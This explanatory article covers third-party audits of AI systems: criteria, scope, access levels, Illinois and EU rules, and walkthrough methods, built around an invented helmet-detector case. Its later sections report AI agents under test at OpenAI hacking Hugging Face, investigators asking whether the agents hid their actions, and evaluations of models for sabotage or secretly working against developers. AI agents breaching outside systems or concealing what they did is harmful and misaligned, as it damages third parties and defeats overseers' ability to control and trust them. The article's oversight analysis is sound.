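# Third-party audits of AI systems: how auditors examine design, data and governance records

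## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of both the system's developer and its user examines the system against criteria stated beforehand. The organisation under examination is the auditee. The criteria may be a law, a technical standard, the auditee's own policy or a claim in its sales literature. The auditor gathers evidence, judges how far the system and the people responsible for it meet the criteria, and writes a conclusion. Assurance is the auditors' term for the degree of confidence that this conclusion gives its readers.

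Most of this vocabulary is older than AI. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. Under ISO's definition, evidence must be a record, a measurement or a statement that someone else could check. Auditors have limited time and money, so they usually work from samples, and their conclusions almost never rest on all the available evidence. ISO wrote the guide for management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation pursues its objectives, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence.

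Writers on AI define "audit" differently. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes the MIT Press book *Auditing AI*, which broadly defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. Danaé Metaxa, one of the book's co-authors, describes auditing more narrowly in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, as probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also limit audits to outcomes. They use "assurance", a term borrowed from accounting, for a wider examination that includes how people built the system, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive to them.

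The wider meaning is more useful, as an invented case in Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, shows. An insurer uses AI to set premiums, and customers complain. An auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town get higher quotes. The cause is old data, from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and had accidents. The auditor can find this only with access to the insurer's systems and development practices, so anyone who has to fix the pattern needs the insurer's records as well as the test results.

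### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and inspections

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, Bogen (2025) warns that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and so expect the wrong things from each. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit can contain both. Running a thousand photographs through a face-matching program and counting the errors is an evaluation, whoever does it. The count becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a stated criterion, such as a maximum error rate, and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

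Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make the system produce harmful outputs or expose a weakness. Bogen points out that the term covers two jobs that need different testers. Discovering harms that nobody foresaw requires a broad mix of people with few restrictions, whereas testing a particular safeguard requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A red team that finds ten failures has shown that they exist, but it has not measured how often they occur in ordinary use or compared the system with a standard unless someone designed the exercise to do so.

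Certification is a decision that something meets a standard. It is normally based on an audit, but many audits produce a list of findings and no certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes some current policy proposals for new bodies, called "independent verification organizations", that would certify AI models against specific claims or requirements.

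Inspection by a regulator is harder to separate from audit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising another report, describes regulatory inspection as a check, typically by regulators and auditors, that a system complies with the rules where it operates. ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits among third-party audits. In practice, an inspector acts under legal powers and may be able to impose a penalty, while a commissioned auditor works under agreed terms and can only report. The difference is smaller where a law requires the audit.

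### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf, such as a consultant who reports privately to management. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is a government agency or an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body.

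The AI literature uses labels such as "third-party" inconsistently. Farley and Lansang reserve "third-party" for researchers who test a system without the company's knowledge or approval, and use "external" for auditors whom the company hires, which is nearly the reverse of ISO usage. Kim and colleagues count as third-party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO would treat as an internal auditor. Bogen takes a more informative approach, avoiding the labels and treating independence as a matter of degree. It depends on whether the developer controls which systems the assessors look at, what they may ask and whether they publish.

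### Where the practice comes from

Third-party audits of AI systems take their basic arrangement from financial audits. In 1844, when the owners of large firms increasingly did not run them, the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. In the 1980s, financial auditors began to examine not only past transactions but also the processes that might cause future errors. Brundage and colleagues take from this history a method for letting outsiders review confidential material. They also warn of what they call the expectations gap, in which the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

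Engineering contributed the practice of examining whole systems. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) trace audits of how aircraft components and software work together back to the 1960s, and mention similar audits of military software and its subcontractors. They find that the aerospace audits meet three conditions: the auditors are independent and external, the process follows a standard and leaves an audit trail, and the tests take place at the level of the fault, so a system-wide fault requires a test of the whole system. Computer security added penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weak points. This is closely related to red teaming.

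The outside tests that made AI auditing widely known have a different origin. Bogen connects them to field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers used controlled comparisons to see whether landlords treated people differently. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the same approach to study online advertising. According to Nandi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Sweeney found that Google ads were 25 per cent more likely to suggest arrest records for names that sounded Black than for names that sounded white.

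In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that classified faces by gender. They compared error rates across combinations of gender and skin type, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Bogen reports that three major vendors later narrowed the gaps substantially, and that the researchers themselves credit the audit with this.

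*Gender Shades* was independent and had a clear measure, but no vendor had agreed to it, and it had access only to inputs and outputs. Such work depends on access that a company can withdraw. Farley and Lansang recount that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its terms of service.

A commercial market has since developed alongside academic auditing. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK's AI assurance market at over 524 companies, a relatively small share of them third-party firms. Auditing the developers of the most capable general-purpose models is a newer practice. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing of these developers in their full sense, with deep access to non-public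 information, did not yet exist. But they counted a review by the evaluation group METR among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR had examined a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

### The parts of a system, and an invented example

To follow an audit, a reader needs a few terms from machine learning. A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score. Its architecture specifies which operations run, in what order, and how their results feed into one another. Its weights are numbers used in those operations. Engineers choose the architecture, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on many examples, called the training data. Engineers keep other examples, called the test data, out of training so that they can measure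 how the finished model performs on new examples. They also choose settings that control the training. Farley and Lansang note that these settings are not part of the resulting model, so an auditor generally has to find them in the developer's records.

In this invented example, a developer supplies building firms with cameras that warn when a worker on site wears no helmet. The developer built the detector from a public pretrained model, which someone else had trained on a general collection of images and released, and adapted it using 40,000 labelled images from 12 building sites. For each head in the picture, the detector returns a score between 0 and 1 for "no helmet". The system alerts the site manager when a score is above a set threshold, here 0.6, so it reports a head that scores 0.63 but not one that scores 0.58.

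The score is not necessarily a probability. Among heads that score around 0.6, the share that really are bare could be well above or below 60 per cent, and you can only find out by testing. Lowering the threshold catches more bare heads but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

A version is one fixed combination of weights, software and settings. If the developer of the invented system changed the threshold to 0.7, the weights would stay the same, but the building site would get a different system, with different errors. Bogen therefore asks auditors to disclose which version they examined.

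### Model, application, organisation

An audit of the invented detector as a model would run labelled images through it and count the mistakes. An audit of the application would take in the cameras, the threshold, the alert and the manager who receives it. At the level of the organisation, the auditor would ask who approved the threshold, what happens to complaints, and whether anyone retests the system after a change. (Farley and Lansang cut the subject differently, into data, model and deployment, which has the merit of giving data a place of its own.)

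There are strong reasons for an audit to examine more than the model. In-Q-Tel (2023), a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, concluded from its own AI audits that auditors should examine the tool as well as the model, because "risk requires a use case". A hard-hat detector that misses one bare-headed worker in twenty may be tolerable as a supplement to a foreman's rounds but dangerous as a replacement for them. Davis and colleagues begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Incident analyses point to control software that went into service without adequate review and to pilots who lacked training for the errors it could cause. Testing one component in isolation would have been a poor way to find either problem.

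Practice lags behind the argument for auditing whole systems. According to a count cited by Davis and colleagues, 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent target the full system. In their own review, they found 58 documents on AI audits that look at how parts of a system fit together, and nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

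Narrow audits do have an advantage. Bogen observes that a specific measure with a defined standard often gets a company to act, and she gives *Gender Shades*, with its one table of error rates, as an example. The risk is that people focus on the number and don't ask what else might be wrong. A sensible audit of the invented helmet system would count its mistakes and also look for other problems.

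### The course of an engagement

An audit usually begins with the auditor and whoever commissioned the work agreeing on the criteria, scope and access, and checking that the audit is feasible. The auditor then gathers documents, such as design descriptions, test results and records of past decisions, and uses them to plan the visit. In the walkthrough that follows, staff show step by step how one case passes through the system. For the invented helmet detector, that case might be a single camera frame, followed from the lens to the manager's phone. The auditor then samples records and runs trials to test whether the documents and the staff's explanations are accurate. The auditor compares the results with the criteria, discusses the findings with the auditee at a closing meeting and writes the report. A later follow-up establishes whether the auditee has corrected the problems found. ISO's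 guide describes much the same sequence, though in practice the stages overlap, and the auditor may return to the documents after a surprising test result.

Even from the few facts given about the invented helmet system, an auditor would want to know before the first visit which public model the developer started from, and which version. The auditor would also have questions about the training images. The 40,000 images average about 3,300 per site, but one large site might have supplied half of them, and frames taken seconds apart by the same camera are nearly identical. Variety matters more than the number of images here, because a thirteenth site may have different light, camera heights or helmet colours. For judging how well the system would work at a new site, the developer in effect has 12 examples rather than 40,000. The auditor would therefore ask how many images the developer held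 back for testing, and whether any came from a site that was absent from the training data. Other useful questions are how many of the images show a bare head, and who decided so when the picture was unclear.

The auditor needs to know who chose the threshold of 0.6, on what evidence, and whether every site uses it. The alert needs a similar history, because a site manager may act on each warning if there are a handful a day but mute the phone if there are hundreds. The log of alerts omits the errors that matter most, which are the bare heads the detector misses. To estimate how many it misses, the auditor needs stored footage or an independent count on site.

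Whether anyone can answer such questions depends largely on what the developer wrote down and kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls this auditability, which includes the availability and traceability of the data, decisions and processes behind a system. If nobody at the invented company recorded why the threshold is 0.6, the auditor can still measure its effect, but cannot confirm that anyone weighed the missed helmets against the false alarms before choosing it.

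## Agreeing the criteria, the scope and the auditor's access

A building firm that commissions an audit of the invented helmet detector will probably ask whether the system is safe. An auditor can't answer that until the parties define "safe", because two competent people could study the same evidence and still disagree about what the word requires. The parties also have to agree which parts of the system the audit covers and what the auditor may examine. The auditee normally takes part in this negotiation, and it can avoid an adverse finding later by securing favourable terms.

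### From an aim to testable criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a method for this step called the criterion audit. Its criteria are conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, drawn from a "normative framework" such as a law. The system must satisfy all of them to count as compliant. Each criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the engagement. "The detector treats workers fairly" is too vague to meet this requirement. "The detector never misses a bare head" is clear enough, but no finite amount of footage could confirm it.

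For the helmet system, the parties might start from the harm they fear, which is that someone works without a helmet under a moving load and nobody warns them. They could then write a criterion such as "At each site, when a worker in view of a camera goes without a helmet for ten seconds or more, the system alerts the manager within 30 seconds in at least 95 per cent of cases." The numbers here are invented.

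Most of those phrases settle something the parties would otherwise argue about after the test. "At each site" prevents a good result at one site from hiding a bad one at another. Counting occasions instead of frames prevents one worker, filmed for a minute, from counting as hundreds of successes. "Alerts the manager" means the test covers the phone network as well as the detector. The parties also need a limit on false alarms, say ten per site per day, because a system that raised an alert for every head would meet the detection criterion. They might also require that a named person approved the threshold of 0.6 in writing, after seeing the error rates at other thresholds.

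The criterion still needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. Suppose the auditor stages *n* bare-headed occasions at one site and the system catches them all. If its true miss rate were 5 per cent and the occasions were independent, the chance of this result would be 0.95 to the power *n*. For 20 occasions that is about 36 per cent, so 20 catches out of 20 prove little. The chance first drops below 5 per cent at 59 occasions. If the system misses one, the auditor needs 93 occasions to reach the same confidence. Testing twelve sites at 59 occasions each takes 708 staged trials. The client may decide to pay for fewer sites or accept a weaker claim, and it is much better to discuss this before signing.

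Either the auditor or the auditee can run the tests. In what the *Framework* calls direct assessment, the auditor runs them, with full or mediated access to the model. In indirect verification, the auditee runs them and submits the results, and the auditor judges the quality of the evidence and the procedures behind it. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification saves effort where a large auditee has a competent internal audit team. An auditor can combine them, for instance by accepting the helmet developer's laboratory tests of its cameras but running the site trials independently.

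A criterion audit ends in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* contrasts this with a risk assessment, which produces an open-ended list of concerns. However, a harm that no criterion covers has no effect on the audit's result. For example, the system could pass every criterion above even if the helmet cameras also recorded private conversations.

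### How a narrow boundary can mislead

The system boundary separates what the audit covers from what it leaves out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cameras cover 70 per cent of the occasions on which someone on site goes bare-headed, the detector catches 95 per cent of those, and the manager acts on 60 per cent of the alerts. If these rates don't affect one another, someone speaks to the worker on 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40 per cent, of occasions. An audit limited to the detector would correctly report 95 per cent, but a firm deciding whether to cut back the foreman's rounds needs the 40 per cent figure, which also takes in the cameras' coverage and the manager's response.

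Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and treating the result as if it described the whole. For developers of the most capable models, they want audits to cover computing hardware and governance as well as software. They also want audits to include models that the company uses only internally, since those can cause harm without reaching a customer. They accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area, provided that other audits cover the rest. A narrow audit is cheaper and can go deeper, and it does no harm if the report states what was excluded alongside the result.

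The parties may also disagree about what scope they agreed. In December 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) described such a dispute at the AI developer OpenAI. The company had invited Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, to place six evaluators at the company for four months. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If both sides published the scope they had agreed in writing, outsiders could judge whose account was accurate.

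How long the findings remain valid also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when an assumption stops being true. The contract for the invented helmet audit could provide that the result lapses if the developer changes the threshold, retrains the detector or switches cameras.

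### Where the criteria come from

The most convenient criteria are those spelled out in law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion, and the *Framework* shows how to derive audit criteria from it. Many other laws and proposals require an audit but give little guidance on how to conduct one, so auditors invent their own procedures and their audits are hard to compare. In such cases the parties may use accepted industry practice, a standard or the auditee's own statements as criteria. If the helmet developer advertises "95 per cent accuracy" in its brochure, the auditor can test that claim after establishing what the figure is a percentage of.

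Criteria that the auditee wrote are the easiest to agree on and the most open to abuse, because a cautious company can limit its promises to what it already does. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria and measures, and want the criteria protected against gaming. The *Framework* requires criteria to be public, but auditors can mostly reconcile this with preventing gaming by keeping the details of the tests secret, as an examination board publishes the syllabus but withholds the questions until the day. For example, an auditor can publish the 95 per cent requirement without announcing which sites or hours the trials will cover.

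### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, relies on criteria that the auditee writes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year.

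The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with revenue above $500 million that train general-purpose models using very large amounts of computing power. The maker of a helmet detector would fall far short of that definition.

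Each of these developers must write, publish and annually update a "frontier AI framework". The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". According to the official summary, the framework must address subjects including cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with its framework.

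The state chooses the subjects that a developer's framework must cover, and the developer decides what to promise about them. An auditor can check a promise to test every model for a particular dangerous ability and to withhold any model that exceeds a stated limit. A company that promises only to consider suitable precautions gives its auditor very little to check, so its report may well show fewer problems than that of a company that made the stricter promise. Publishing the framework is a partial safeguard, because outsiders can compare what different companies have promised.

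According to LegiScan's summary, the Act sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results. Carahsoft, a US technology reseller, adds in a guide to the Act that the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and must also be sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act exempts some information from Illinois's freedom-of-information law, so a request to the state may not recover what a developer has redacted. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

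### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, the criteria for "high-risk" systems are legal requirements on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, usually the developer, must show that a system meets them before selling it. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. Some scholars regard it as a form of audit, though in many cases the provider does the assessment itself.

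Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out who assesses high-risk systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk. For seven of them, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control, the provider assesses the system itself through "internal control", with no outside body involved.

The exception is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Providers of these systems may still assess themselves if they have fully applied European standards that the Commission has recognised, or equivalent specifications. A provider that has applied the standards only in part, or has none to apply, must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public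 regulator does the assessment instead.

AI that is a safety component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift, goes through the procedure in that law. Whether an outside body is needed then depends on the product.

The category depends on what a system is for. If building firms used alerts from the invented helmet detector to evaluate individual workers, the detector would probably count as an employment system, and the developer would do its own assessment. If the developer added face recognition to identify workers without helmets, the system could move into the biometric category and might need assessment by a notified body.

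Where a notified body is involved, Annex VII to the Act requires it to examine the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. The notified body can have full access to the training and test data where it needs this for its task, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

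The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

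The auditor needs enough access to test the system against the criteria, whoever sets them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). White-box access is full access, so the auditor can see all the activations, calculate how changes to the weights would alter the output, and fine-tune the model (train it further).

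On the invented helmet system, an auditor with black-box access could hold photographs up to a camera and see whether an alert arrived. A head that scored 0.58 and one that scored 0.05 would look the same, since neither triggers an alert. An auditor who could also see the scores could work out the error rates at any threshold from a single set of trials, and check whether 0.6 was a sensible choice. With white-box access, the auditor could investigate whether the detector responds to helmets or just to patches of bright yellow.

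Charnock and colleagues list three matters to negotiate, which are access to the model, information and time. Information includes details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. Time, in their scheme, ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators may be unable to design tests for the particular model or rerun a test that went wrong. More generous terms can reveal dangerous abilities that a hurried evaluator missed and show that others were overstated.

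Charnock and colleagues build three access levels from these elements. They believe the levels correspond to three phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what this means in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the EU code | When it might suit |
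|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The last column is difficult to apply because someone must evaluate a new model before anyone can know that it poses little risk, and before release that is normally the developer. A developer that underestimates its model's risk would therefore offer the lowest level of access to a model that outsiders need to examine closely. A contract could reduce this problem by letting the auditor move to a higher level of access when early results are worrying.

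Deeper access is also more useful for some tasks than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that more data and computing power can sometimes make up for less access, so the two sides can negotiate one in exchange for the other.

### What the auditor takes on trust

The access levels describe what an auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The assurance levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word.

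At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for developers of frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose systems. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less for granted and examines the relevant systems, processes and risks more fully. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter that could affect the conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for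 research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

If these levels are applied loosely to the invented helmet system, an AAL-1 auditor would test the copy of the detector that the developer supplied and accept the developer's word that the same copy runs on the building sites. An AAL-2 auditor would also read the change records, interview engineers and compare the supplied copy with the one on site. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had swapped the software for the visit, edited the logs or kept a second set of records. That is at least imaginable for one modest camera system, but a large AI developer has many models, changes them constantly and has many more places to hide something.

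### The contract, and the developers' objections

Developers have reasons to resist deep access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with grey-box access could use the probabilities a model returns to work out its size and architecture, which are trade secrets. Evaluators who test safeguards learn how to get round them, and that knowledge would be dangerous if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from employees who may be busy preparing a release. Goyal and colleagues also cite the privacy of people whose data a company holds.

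Most of the proposed safeguards against leaks come from other industries. Lawyers can draw up non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement. The company can issue temporary accounts that show each auditor only what the task requires, and log every file opened. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room on the company's premises, or study a model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what is too sensitive to share. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that such measures can probably deal with the risk. The company can also save staff time by appointing a single contact person.

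Some protective measures weaken the audit, however. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations between AI developers and evaluators who are to work inside the developers' offices. One idea under discussion is to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work, but an engineer may speak less freely with a colleague from management in the room. Another is to bar an evaluator placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but also leave evaluators more dependent on a single client.

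The contract must also specify who chooses the tests. Brundage and colleagues favour a standard process that lets auditors choose their own methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. In the helmet audit, the auditor should be free to choose the sites and hours of the trials without giving notice. If the auditor finds that one manager muted the alerts in March, they should be able to ask about the other managers, even though neither party foresaw the question when signing.

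Publication is often the hardest term to agree. The *Framework* notes that neither the results nor the procedures of most algorithm audits are published, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and it requires at least limited disclosure for a criterion audit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public could receive a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

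The largest developers have publicly endorsed that principle. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence". *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reported that outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

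A third person told Reuters that the information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reading rooms and temporary accounts protect that information while the auditor studies it, but they don't settle what the auditor may disclose afterwards. The parties need a rule for disclosure in the contract. One option is to let the company remove defined kinds of detail while the auditor keeps the right to say that something important is missing.

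### The terms of one outside investigation

A similar rule applied in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data and to fill gaps they had reported.

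The parties agreed on seven questions, such as which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and it set the dates that the investigation covered. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. None of the seven questions could be answered with a pass or a fail, so this was an investigation rather than an audit against criteria.

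The investigators' access doesn't fit any of the three access levels described by Charnock and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, so in that respect they had less than black-box access. But they read about 1,300 unredacted records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

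Because of that restriction, the investigators' right to ask for more records was valuable. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of intrusion, and it later supplied a much broader set. The investigators then took a random sample of 100 messages between agents and searched their records for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on the auditee for samples could use a similar check.

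METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, so readers know whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered.

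Goyal and colleagues cite these terms as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents, while METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgements are reasonable, given that OpenAI let the investigators in by agreement. METR acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, the investigators were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. A legal right of access would have given them less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

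## Walking auditors through the system's design

Once the terms are settled, the auditor reads the design documents and then asks the people who built the system to show how it handles one real case. This session is called a walkthrough, and financial auditors have the most exact instructions for it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin until it appears in the financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the staff what the procedure requires of them. The auditor also asks about other kinds of transaction, because one transaction shows only one route through the process.

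In an AI audit, the auditor usually follows one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, through the system to its consequence for a person. At each step the auditor asks what happens, who can change it and what record it leaves. The auditor should choose the input, because a developer will naturally pick one the system handles well.

### One frame, from the camera to the log

Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical helmet detector picks an alert from a Tuesday morning at site 7, when a worker stood bareheaded about 20 metres from the camera. The details that follow are also hypothetical.

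The camera produces a frame 1,920 pixels wide, which at that distance covers 40 metres of the site, so a head 25 centimetres across is 12 pixels wide. Because anyone with a ladder can re-aim the camera, the auditor asks whether the installer records its position. The frame is a good record of that position if the developer keeps it.

Software then shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, the largest size the detector accepts, which leaves the head 4 pixels across. An engineer can change this step with a line of code, and the step leaves no record unless the developer saves the smaller image. The auditor asks to see the image exactly as the detector receives it, which the site manager has probably never seen.

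The detector draws a box around the head and returns a score of 0.63 for "no helmet". The developer's machine-learning team can change the detector by releasing new weights, so a useful record includes the model version with the score. Since 0.63 is above the threshold of 0.6, the system prepares an alert. When the auditor asks who can change the threshold, the engineer opens a settings page where support staff can adjust it for each site. If the page overwrites the old value, nobody can tell what the threshold was last month.

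The alert goes to the manager's phone through an outside messaging company. The engineer mentions, when asked, that the software suppresses repeat alerts from the same camera for five minutes. Because of this rule, which is missing from the documents, a second bare-headed worker who arrives two minutes later triggers no alert. The manager can also mute the phone. The developer may log only that an alert was sent, not whether it was delivered or opened.

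The manager speaks to the worker and taps "resolved", but the tap is not proof that they spoke. The auditor compares the log entry with what they saw at each earlier step, and asks who can edit or delete entries and how long the developer keeps them. A second walkthrough should start from stored footage of a bare head that the system missed. Processing in that case stops at the threshold or earlier, and the auditor can see what evidence a failure leaves.

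*AS 2201*, a PCAOB standard, ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking, watching, inspecting documents and performing the control again. For the helmet system, an engineer's statement that the threshold is 0.6 is the weakest evidence. Watching the engineer open the settings page is better, and reading the file behind the page is better still. The auditor gets the strongest evidence by feeding in stored frames that score just above and just below 0.6 and seeing which cause an alert. Under the standard, asking alone does not provide sufficient evidence that a control works. A walkthrough that also includes watching and inspecting is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. It may also be enough to judge operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked in practice over a period, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did.

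### What the auditor reads

Each document supports some conclusions and leaves others open.

| Artefact | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture diagram | The intended components and how they connect | That the running system still looks like this |
| Code repository | The instructions engineers wrote, and who changed them when | That this code is running on site |
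| Configuration files | Thresholds, image sizes and other settings | That no device has its own settings |
| Model registry, a catalogue of trained versions | Which weights the developer released, and when | That a given camera uses them |
| Dependency list | Outside software and pretrained models, with versions | That the list includes code an engineer copied in by hand |
| Training scripts | The training procedure and its settings | That this procedure produced these weights |
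| Model card, a summary of a model's purpose, training and tests | What the developer claims, and the uses it intends | That the claims are true |

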